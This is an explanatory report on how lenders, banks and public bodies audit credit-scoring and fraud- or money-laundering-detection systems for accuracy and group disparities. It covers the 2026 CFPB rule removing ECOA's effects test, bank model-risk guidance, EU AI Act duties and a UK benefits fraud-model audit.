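The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises America's national banks, told them to compare each scoring model's actual performance with its expected performance periodically. It also warned that a model might include characteristics with a disparate impact.

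### The steps of a lender's review

A review usually starts with a stability report, which compares the scores and features of recent applicants with those of the people in the development data, typically using the population stability index (PSI). The report can be produced immediately, but it cannot show whether the scores still predict default.

Back-testing checks a credit model's calibration on loans old enough to judge. If far more borrowers default than the model predicted, the model probably underestimated their risk, unless something like a recession hit many of them together. A twelve-month back-test covers only people who applied at least a year ago. It also leaves out rejected applicants, unless the lender uses reject inference or approves some applicants at random.

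The next step is a disparity test, which usually uses the disparate-impact ratio, or one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. This ratio is more informative in lending than in fraud detection because lenders reject a far larger share of people than fraud systems flag, but it can still hide a large difference. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the lender rejects applicants in the second group four times as often. When the lender has not recorded race, the analyst must estimate it with a method such as BISG.

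If the ratio is low, the lender looks for the features responsible and checks whether it has a business justification for them. For example, a minimum income for an overdraft may exclude more women than men. The lender can defend this minimum by showing that income predicts whether people repay that amount of credit. With a complex model, an analyst can remove one feature at a time, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy and the approval gap change.

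The last step is to search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Such models often exist because many combinations of features predict default about equally well. Analysts can drop or replace features, change how the model learns, or train many versions and compare them. They should then test the chosen version on new data, because it may have looked fairest by chance. For example, if a group has 500 applicants and a 40% approval rate, compared with 60% for everyone else, the ratio of the two rates has a standard error of about 0.04, even if the 60% is exact.

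The last three steps follow a legal standard that American lenders call the effects test. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes the official commentary that applied until July 2026. Under that commentary, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet "as well" by means with a less disparate impact. The commentary did not put a number on "as well", so it left open how much accuracy a lender had to give up for a fairer model.

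### A study of 20,000 loan applications

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) measured this trade-off on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. The study compared approval rates for a disadvantaged group, defined by both ethnic and socio-economic background, with those for other applicants. The table also shows what each ratio would mean if the lender approved a hypothetical 60% of the other applicants.

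| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio | Approval rate in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, the simple model | 0.734 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | 35% |
| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower | 0.85 | 51% |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 | 50% |

The neural network was more accurate than the simple model but had a larger disparity. Neither model passes the four-fifths rule, and the simple model had a disparity even though it did not use sensitive attributes as inputs.

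The simple model also had an equal-opportunity difference of −0.165, meaning that among applicants who repaid, the approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group. The gap in false-positive rates is the same size. The difference among repayers is stronger evidence of unfairness than the ratio alone, because a difference in default rates could explain a gap in approvals but cannot by itself justify rejecting people who would repay. The figure may not hold for all applicants, since lenders observe repayment only for people who received a loan.

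Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training:

weight = share of all applicants with that outcome ÷ share of the group with that outcome

Suppose the disadvantaged group makes up a fifth of applicants and 25% of its members default, compared with 12.75% of everyone else, so the overall default rate is 15.2%. Each defaulter in the group then counts as 0.152 ÷ 0.25, or 0.61 of a case, and each member who repaid counts as 0.848 ÷ 0.75, or 1.13. After weighting, both groups have a default rate of 15.2%, so the model is less likely to penalise features that merely indicate group membership. The lender needs to know people's groups during training but not when it scores new applicants.

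Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the credit model's output. The credit model learns to predict default while making the applicant's group as hard as possible to predict. Alcarva also tested a reject-option adjustment, which changes decisions on applicants near the threshold.

A loss of 1.1 AUC points means that when the model compares a defaulter with a borrower who repays, it ranks the wrong one as riskier in about 11 more of every 1,000 pairs. This loss would reduce the AUC to 0.723 if it applied to the simple model, or to 0.781 if it applied to the neural network. If it applied to the network, the reweighed network would be both more accurate and less unequal than the simple model. Adversarial debiasing already achieves both, with an AUC of 0.765 and a ratio of 0.84.

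Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. The evidence supports that for this lender, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks applicants. The simple model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and what happened, was 0.162, and lower is better. Predicting a 15.2% chance of default for every applicant would score 0.129 (0.152 × 0.848) if 15.2% of applicants in the test data defaulted. The model's probabilities therefore seem to have been poorly calibrated, although it ranked applicants usefully. Developers often cause this by making defaults artificially common in the training data.

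Reweighing can also disturb calibration. If the disadvantaged group defaults more often, a model trained as though it did not may underestimate its members' risk. A lender should back-test the new model separately for each group before using it to set loan prices. Data from one lender cannot show how well these corrections last as applicants change.

### The rule change of April 2026

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in effect since 21 July, removed the effects test from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for an effects test. It still prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently on a protected ground, and from deliberately using a neutral criterion as a proxy for such a ground.

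Suppose an American lender used a neural network like Alcarva's, with a ratio of 0.58 for a racial minority. The model does not use race, and nobody designed it to exclude anyone. Under the old test, the lender might have had to justify the model and explain why it had not chosen the reweighed version. Under the CFPB's reading, ECOA does not prohibit the model.

The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the results of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, prohibits refusing to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other grounds, and the CFPB does not regard that wording as a reference to results. The regulation's original drafters had relied on congressional committee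 reports, which the CFPB considers too weak to justify the test without support in the statute's text.

The CFPB also objects on practical and constitutional grounds. Lenders who fear liability may adjust their policies to balance outcomes by race, which is itself unequal treatment. They may also avoid new methods, including AI models that could extend credit to more people.

Critics reply that the text covers effects. According to NCLC, "on the basis of" echoes *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims, and Congress had that case in mind when it wrote ECOA. A 1976 Senate report states that courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

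Some critics note that the Act requires courts to consider how intentional a violation was when setting punitive damages. They argue that some violations must therefore be unintentional. The CFPB answers that intent comes in degrees, from recklessness to a deliberate plan.

The most awkward precedent for the CFPB is probably the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans. Like ECOA, that section has no wording about results, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it permits disparate-impact claims. The CFPB answers that the section also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. It argues that ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, all concern practices that would otherwise be intentional discrimination, such as asking about marital status.

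The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, with little analysis of the Act's text, and two have assumed without deciding that they are possible. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the decisions accepting these claims, on other grounds.

Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Many commenters argued that the effects test matters most for automated models, because intent is hard to prove when a model finds its own patterns. The CFPB did not dispute that some neutral but harmful policies would escape liability under ECOA, but called this "a choice of Congress".

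### What lenders can still measure and change

Some lenders that supported the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over the other laws involved. It also left the courts to decide whether a statistical gap could be enough to support a claim of intentional discrimination. A disparity test may therefore still produce legally important evidence, but a lender cannot tell from the rule how much a given ratio would count.

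Choosing a fairer model now carries its own legal risk. The new commentary covers neutral criteria that lenders use as proxies with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people on protected grounds. A rejected applicant might argue that this wording covers reweighing by race. The lender could reply that it applies one model to everyone and merely chose the less unequal of two accurate models. The rule does not settle this. The applicant's argument would be easier to make against a lender that changed individual decisions according to race than against one that found its alternative by removing an unnecessary feature.

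Outside auditors will also have less data on small-business lending. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a separate rule from May 2026 that removes prices, reasons for denial and detailed categories of race and ethnicity from the data those lenders must collect. Without reasons for denial, auditors who see a gap will find it harder to identify which part of the lender's process caused it.

### Housing law, state law and the court cases

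Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other loans secured on homes. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its regulation on such claims, but NCLC notes that the claims are based on the statute and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, applicants must rely mainly on state law.

State protections against disparate impact vary. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* names New York and Illinois as states where courts and enforcement agencies have read fair-lending laws to permit disparate-impact claims. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful. Maryland wrote protections against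 discriminatory effects into its fair-housing law in May 2026. A lender that operates nationally therefore has good reason to run the full review, even though a less demanding one would be lawful for some products in some states.

Applicants can still sue under ECOA itself. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a court could reject the CFPB's interpretation in an ordinary lawsuit against a lender.

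Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The non-profits National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026, with two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, says BLDS provides statistical analysis to lenders and SolasAI makes software for finding and reducing bias in credit models. Both companies know the practice well, and both could lose business if lenders stop searching for fairer models.

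The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA and that the CFPB made it improperly. They object to the 32-day comment period, the cost-benefit analysis, and the authority of the agency's acting director. If they won only on procedure, the CFPB would have to reconsider the rule, but what ECOA permits would remain unsettled.

They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it is in force. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. Consumer Finance Monitor's lawyers expect the lower courts to uphold disparate-impact claims under ECOA if they decide the question, and the Supreme Court to be much more sceptical.

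The second lawsuit began in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced it for NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs, which are the National Urban League (a civil rights group) and an association of community development corporations. Because the two cases are in different federal circuits, appeals courts could reach different answers, which would make a Supreme Court hearing more likely.

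### Guidance on bank models

Bank supervisors have a separate interest in scoring models, because a bank that misjudges its borrowers can fail. From 2011 their main guidance was a letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which distinguishes validation, monitoring and internal audit.

SR 26-2 describes back-testing as one form of outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. The bank sets its own error thresholds for changing the model. Ongoing monitoring covers the time between tests, and the bank chooses how often to report based on the model's importance and how quickly new data arrive. The guidance also covers scores bought from a vendor, which the bank should check for accuracy on its own customers even if it never sees the vendor's code or data.

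The guidance also calls for effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. They need enough expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing that managers act on their findings. For a credit model, a challenger might ask why the back-test excludes loans made in the latest year, or whether a simpler model would perform as well.

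Banks do not have to follow SR 26-2. It states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and at smaller banks only if they rely heavily on complex models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier guidance never required community banks to validate their models every year.

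The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, because they are new and changing quickly. A language model that summarises an applicant's documents for a loan officer would not be covered, although the bank should still decide what controls the model needs. The three agencies plan to ask the public about banks' use of AI. The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules with no statistical basis, such as rejecting anyone with less than a year in their job, even though they can create a disparity as easily as a model can.

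SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If a model wrongly rejects creditworthy people from one group, the harm to them counts as model risk only to the extent that it costs the bank money, for instance through lost customers or a lawsuit. The CFPB's rule narrows the scope for lawsuits, so it may also reduce the model risk that a bank assigns to a disparity. Separately, the OCC removed disparate impact from *Fair Lending* (2023), its handbook for examiners, in July 2025 and rescinded the 1997 guidance on credit scoring in April 2026.

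Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, must validate and approve the credit-score models that they require lenders to use. A rule from their regulator (FHFA, 2019) requires them to consider each model's integrity, reliability and accuracy, and its record of predicting outcomes such as default.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classifies as high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own model is therefore both the provider and the user.

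The EU AI Act requires providers of credit-scoring systems to examine their training, validation and test data before release for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It gives particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. Lending models fit this description because their rejections determine which applicants can supply repayment data for the next model. Under strict conditions, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, so some may not need to rely on proxies. The Act sets no minimum disparate-impact ratio, so a lender still has to choose its measure and defend the result.

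The system must also record events automatically while it runs, so that others can trace how it worked. Providers and users have to keep these logs for a suitable period of at least six months, although banks keep them under their existing record-keeping rules. Six months would be too short to audit a credit model, because a twelve-month default rate takes at least a year to observe. A lender needs to keep the original scores, model versions and decisions until it can compare them with repayments.

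After release, the provider must run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Users must also monitor the system and report serious problems. Banks can meet some of these duties through the internal controls that financial law already requires.

The Act's duties for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but their start date is now reported as December 2027. If that date holds, European lenders have about another year before the Act requires this work, though banking, data-protection and discrimination laws already apply to their models.

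## Audit rules for fraud, money-laundering and market-abuse detection

Rules for systems that detect fraud, money laundering and market abuse mostly concern whether the system catches enough, and seldom address who is wrongly flagged, whereas rules for credit scoring cover both accuracy and discrimination. Penalties probably explain much of the difference, since regulators fine banks heavily for missing laundered money but rarely for investigating too many honest customers. American discrimination law also covers less of this detection work than it does of credit scoring. ECOA applies to credit, so it does not protect someone whose bank freezes an ordinary deposit account. Another civil rights law forbids racial discrimination in contracts, but the customer has to prove intent.

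Labels are also weaker, because an American bank that suspects money laundering files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and seldom learns whether it was right. Auditors therefore usually call an alert productive if it led to a report. This measures what investigators believed, which may be wrong.

### Testing thresholds from both sides

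Many monitoring systems for money laundering are sets of fixed rules, such as one that flags any customer who deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a month. Threshold testing checks whether a rule's cutoff is set at the right level. *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), describes raising and lowering thresholds in a test environment and measuring how the output changes.

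In above-the-line testing, the bank looks at alerts just over the threshold. If hardly any were productive, it can raise the threshold. In below-the-line testing, investigators review a sample of cases just under the threshold, which nobody would normally look at. This invented example shows both:

| Cash deposits in the month | Customers | Investigated | Reports filed | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
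| $8,000 to $9,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| $9,000 to $10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| $10,000 to $11,000 | 600 | 600 | 72 | 12% |
| Over $11,000 | 900 | 900 | 270 | 30% |

Customers just below the threshold look almost as suspicious as those just above it. Lowering the threshold to $9,000 would add about 1,000 investigations a month, of which about 100, or 10%, would lead to reports. Lowering it again to $8,000 would add about 2,000 more investigations but only about 20 reports. The samples are small, so the 10% could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 15%.

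If launderers learn the threshold, they will keep their deposits under it, so a rising share of reports just below the threshold may be an early sign that they are adapting. But this test covers only cases near the threshold, so it would miss a gang that spreads $500 deposits over hundreds of accounts. Random reviews or planted cases might reveal that kind of scheme.

The same reviews could reveal unequal treatment. Suppose 400 of the 600 customers just above the threshold belong to one group and 200 to another, and investigators report 15% of the first group and 6% of the second. Because all these customers are close to the threshold, the gap suggests that the rule flags the second group on weaker evidence. The bank already has the results and only needs to split them by group, but no federal money-laundering rule requires it to do so.

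### How U.S. Bank stopped testing

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes a bank that ignored its own threshold tests. U.S. Bank's monitoring software ran 22 rules, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most so that its small team of investigators could keep up. From 2007 it tested samples of transactions just below the caps. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The share was sometimes as high as 80%, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

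Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps for two more years. Another setting blocked new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious its new activity looked. A 2013 review of just three rules found that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. The OCC had urged the bank to have the software independently validated, but the employee who managed it prepared the validations.

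U.S. Bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank agreed to pay FinCEN another $70 million. When the bank re-examined six months of activity, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 reports, about one for every 11 alerts. To find what it had missed, the bank therefore had to investigate many people it had no reason to report.

FinCEN also faulted the bank for leaving customers' citizenship and occupation out of its risk ratings. Adding citizenship may help identify risky accounts, but it exposes honest foreign nationals to more scrutiny. An auditor should measure how many more foreign nationals the bank flags and how often those flags are productive.

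### New York's Part 504

The most detailed American rule on monitoring systems is Part 504, issued by New York's financial regulator. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) notes that federal law had never set out such programmes in comparable detail. The rule's text, as published by Justia, covers both manual and automated systems. An institution must test its system end to end, before and after launch, including, where relevant, the incoming data, the logic of each rule, any models, and the output. It must also document its rules, thresholds and assumptions, and keep analysing whether they are still relevant, which amounts to a check for drift.

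Every year since April 2018, the board or a senior officer has had to certify that the institution's programme complies with Part 504. According to Morgan Lewis' *New York Mandates Economic Sanctions Compliance Program*, institutions must also keep the supporting data for five years, which would let an auditor compare several years of threshold tests. Certification gives directors and senior officers a personal reason to ask how the system is tested, but Part 504 sets no minimum recall and no fixed interval between tests.

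The monitoring requirements in Part 504 do not mention wrongly flagged customers or differences between groups, so a bank could meet them without calculating a false-positive rate. CBUAE recommends threshold testing partly to reduce false positives, and FIAU Malta, in *A Look Through the Obligation of Transaction Monitoring* (2023), expects the alert-handling process to keep false positives to a minimum. But both refer to the total, which can fall while one group's rate rises. CBUAE also wants banks to set separate thresholds for different types of customer and product, which could narrow a disparity or create one.

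### The 2021 statement and its withdrawal

For five years, American banks had separate, non-binding guidance on applying model-risk principles to these systems. The *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), issued by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, described periodic threshold testing and independent validation as prudent for automated monitoring, whether or not the bank called its system a model.

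The statement acknowledged that coverage comes before efficiency in most money-laundering models, so a bank might accept more alerts to miss less laundering. It also recognised that banks often lack the real outcomes needed to test these models in the usual way. It allowed banks to make less important changes without revalidating the model, so that they could respond quickly to criminals. Such changes can still create a gap between groups, as in the example of disguised transfers abroad.

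The three agencies withdrew the statement on 17 April 2026, when they issued SR 26-2. Nothing specific to money laundering replaced it, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The old statement applied to banks of every size, while SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at the largest. SR 26-2 also excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, and many monitoring systems consist of fixed rules. Orrick expects that some simple rule-based systems may drop out of banks' model inventories, the lists that decide which systems get full model-risk treatment.

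The Federal Reserve applies that condition to a process's "design or use", so a complex set of rules might count as a model if a bank set its thresholds by statistical analysis, but not if it guessed them. Oddly, the more careful bank would then face greater expectations under the guidance, although neither bank has to follow it.

Fixed rules need retesting as much as models do. After ten years of 3% inflation, a $10,000 threshold is worth about $7,400 in the prices of the year the bank chose it, so it flags more ordinary customers even if nobody's habits have changed. Banks still have to test their rules in some form, because the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, requires an independent audit function for the whole programme, and Part 504 covers fixed rules in New York. But federally supervised banks elsewhere may check only that a rule runs as written, and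 not whether its threshold still makes sense.

### The proposed federal rule on effectiveness

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a new rule for anti-money-laundering programmes. According to FinCEN (2026), existing rules contain no standard for whether a programme is effective. Under the proposal, a programme is effective if the bank designs it with the required parts (risk-based controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training) and implements it "in all material respects". The proposal sets no minimum for recall or precision, and FinCEN (2026) accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction.

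If a bank has a properly designed programme, regulators could take significant action over its implementation only for significant or systemic failures. U.S. Bank would probably still have been punished under this standard. FinCEN's examples of serious failures include monitoring that fails to capture material volumes of transactions, and repeatedly ignoring warnings as resources become inadequate. A bank could also lose the protection if it does not update its programme after its risks change significantly, which gives it a reason to look for drift.

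Independent testers would have less freedom. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that they should use objective criteria and not substitute their subjective judgement for the bank's. A finding that half the cases just below a threshold led to reports would meet that standard. An objection that too many false alarms fall on one group may be harder to defend, unless the bank's own policies treat that as a problem.

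The proposal does address honest customers in one respect. A 2020 law requires regulators to consider the goal of extending financial services to people who lack them, and FinCEN argues that judging customers case by case would help banks avoid "debanking", which here means refusing or dropping whole categories of customers. This is the clearest exception in the American texts to the usual focus on missed crime. But the proposal only encourages banks to avoid broad exclusions and does not require them to measure false positives by group. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and in late October these programme rules were still proposals.

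The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will go somewhat further when it applies from July 2027. It lets firms process sensitive data such as ethnic origin only if they do not use it to make decisions with biased and discriminatory outcomes. It also requires meaningful human involvement when a firm relies on an automated process to refuse or end a customer relationship. It does not specify how firms should measure bias.

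### Market-abuse surveillance

In the EU and the UK, the Market Abuse Regulation requires trading venues, and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades, to monitor orders and trades for insider dealing and manipulation. They must report suspicious orders and trades without delay. Delegated Regulation 2016/957, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires this surveillance to cover changed and cancelled orders as well as completed trades, and to include human analysis.

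Firms must assess their surveillance regularly, at least through a yearly audit and internal review. They must also keep a record for five years of each suspicious case they examined and why they did or did not report it. An auditor can use these records to recheck alerts that analysts dismissed, but not to find abuse that never triggered an alert. The regulation does not set a target for recall or mention people wrongly suspected. Omitting them matters less than it does for bank accounts, since many traders are companies and a false alert usually takes up only an analyst's time.

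The best-known failures involved missing data. In March 2024, the Federal Reserve and the OCC fined JPMorgan Chase about $348 million because its surveillance had gaps on at least 30 trading venues. Two months later, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined the bank $200 million over billions of orders it had not monitored. The bank had assumed that data arriving directly from exchanges were complete. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Citigroup's London trading business £12.6 million in 2022, partly because it had taken 18 months to identify and assess its specific market-abuse risks. The FCA's newsletter *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes other firms whose surveillance failed because of missing data or faulty alert logic.

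Such failures can go unnoticed for years because a lack of alerts can be mistaken for a lack of abuse. Drift monitors may not help, because if a feed was incomplete from the start, the same orders are missing from both the reference period and the current data. Comparing order counts works better. If an exchange recorded 50 million orders yesterday and the surveillance system loaded 49 million, the missing million have to be traced. Auditors can then plant orders in a test feed to check whether the alert logic works.

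### Payment fraud data as an outside check

Payment fraud has victims who complain, so outsiders can compare what got through. EU technical standards from 2018 make use of this. They let a payment firm skip strong authentication, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, for remote payments that its own risk analysis rates as safe. The firm's fraud rate, measured by value, has to stay within a limit that depends on the size of the payment:

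| Remote card payment of up to | Highest fraud rate allowed |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.01% |

The firm calculates its fraud rate over a rolling 90 days. If the rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row, the firm has to stop using the exemption for payments of that size. Auditors must examine the method, the model and the reported fraud rates every year, and an external auditor has to do this in the first year and at least every three years after that. These requirements are much closer to a performance test than anything in the money-laundering rules. However, customers may report fraud late, which can make the latest 90-day rate too low.

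Britain's reimbursement rules provide another check. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Refund claims give both banks labelled examples of fraud they missed. The payments regulator has also published figures for individual firms, including how much scam money their accounts received. A high figure suggests a firm is poor at detecting money mules, though it may also reflect the kind of customers the firm has.

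None of these figures include honest payments that a bank wrongly blocked. Suppose the payment company lowers its threshold, which raises recall from 80% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1%. Successful frauds fall from 200 to 100 per million payments, so its published fraud rate halves. The honest payments it flags rise from 4,995 to 9,990 per million, but outsiders don't see this increase.

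### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Its preamble also says that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk. Bank systems for monitoring money laundering and market abuse are not on the high-risk list either. It is less clear whether the fraud exception applies if a lender uses one score both to detect false applications and to judge whether applicants will repay.

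The main argument for the exception is that fraud teams may need to change a detector within days, and compliance work before each major change could leave customers exposed to fraud. Detailed documentation could also help fraudsters if it leaked. A declined card payment usually does less harm than a refused loan, since the customer can often pay another way.

But a fraud system can also lead a bank to refuse someone an account or freeze their savings, which may be worse than being refused a loan. In the experiments on bank-account applications, the models that caught the most fraud flagged honest older applicants far more often than honest younger ones. A European bank could use such a model solely to detect fraud without having to examine its data for bias under the AI Act. Frequent updates make this gap more serious because retraining can create a disparity. The secrecy argument is also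 weaker than it seems, since a bank can show a regulator its error rates without publishing its rules. The need for speed justifies exempting urgent updates from advance checks, but the system's false positives should still be audited later.

European data-protection law still restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and discrimination law still covers many banking services. But someone who has been wrongly flagged may struggle to use either if the bank will not explain what happened.

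### Closed and frozen accounts

There is little evidence on which groups lose accounts by mistake. American and British regulators do not regularly publish wrongful closures or freezes by ethnicity, religion or nationality, so nobody outside the banks can calculate a false-positive rate for each group. In a 2022 survey by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, about a quarter of American Muslims reported trouble with a bank, roughly twice the share among the general public. The difference is a reason to investigate, but the survey covered many kinds of trouble and relied on self-reports, so it cannot establish how often detection systems were wrong.

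In 2023 the FCA asked 34 British banks and payment firms about account closures. It found no evidence that they had closed accounts mainly because of customers' political views. That finding relied on the firms' own records of why they closed accounts. It does not establish whether they made more mistakes with some ethnic or religious groups than with others.

American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report, which makes mistakes harder to find. According to Morrison Foerster, regulators clarified in September 2026 that banks may still say that a closure or freeze could relate to suspected fraud, and may ask where money came from. This gives honest customers a chance to correct an error. If banks record these corrections, an auditor can compare how often decisions were reversed for each group and how long the accounts stayed frozen. But some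 customers are less likely to complain than others, so a group with few reversals may still have had many mistakes.

A FinCEN proposal from November 2026 would let banks ask the owners of business customers about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). It would also stop banks from accepting a taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when identifying these owners. Many immigrants have only a taxpayer identification number, so honest immigrant business owners would probably face more questions and refusals.

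Comments on the proposal are due by 19 January 2027. WilmerHale warns that Congress, states or a future administration may examine how banks justified such questions. A bank that asks them should therefore record why it asked, what it found, and whether it refused or closed the account. An auditor could then use those records to test whether the extra checks find more wrongdoing or only burden more honest people.

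## What audits of government detection systems found

Banks rarely publish figures on how their detection systems treat different groups, but a few public bodies have. The most detailed figures come from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which uses a model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment, and an advance is a loan to cover that wait.

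The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require a face-to-face appointment before it paid a Universal Credit (UC) advance. After it let people apply online, fraudsters exploited the change. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites a National Audit Office estimate of 100,000 fraudulent requests in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department introduced its anti-fraud model in 2021 as one of several controls.

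### The advances audit

The audit, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The model uses details of the claim to score each request before payment. A member of staff reviews the evidence for high-scoring requests and approves or refuses the advance.

The department compares groups on two measures. "Risking disparity" compares the share of requests that the model refers to staff. "Outcome disparity" compares the share of those referrals that staff refuse to pay, so it is an outcome test. For each measure, analysts divide a group's share by the largest group's share. They test whether the ratio differs significantly from 1, and call it notable if it falls outside the four-fifths range of 0.80 to 1.25. If someone made several requests, analysts count only one, chosen at random.

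Apart from a tiny group aged 66 or over, claimants aged 55 to 65 fared worst. The model referred them 2.80 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the referrals were right only 0.58 times as often. It referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Referrals of non-UK nationals were right 0.97 times as often, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Who gets wrong referrals

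The department published only ratios, so readers cannot see what share of each group the model wrongly referred. But they can work out how those shares compare. Suppose the model refers a share r of the comparison group's requests, and a share p of those referrals is right. Wrong referrals then make up r(1 − p) of that group's requests. If the model refers another group R times as often, and those referrals are right k times as often, wrong referrals make up Rr(1 − kp) of its requests. Dividing the second expression by the first gives

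relative rate of wrong referrals = R(1 − kp) ÷ (1 − p)

For claimants aged 55 to 65, this is 2.80(1 − 0.58p) ÷ (1 − p). The result is never below 2.80, and it rises with p. The last two columns of the table show the result for every group at two possible values of p.

| Group (comparison group) | Referred | Referral right | Wrongly referred, if p is 10% | Wrongly referred, if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
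| 16 to 24 (35 to 44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.52 |
| 25 to 34 (35 to 44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 45 to 54 (35 to 44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 55 to 65 (35 to 44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.93 | 3.30 |
| 66 and over (35 to 44) | 49.24 | 0.23 | 53 | 65 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.28 | 2.30 |
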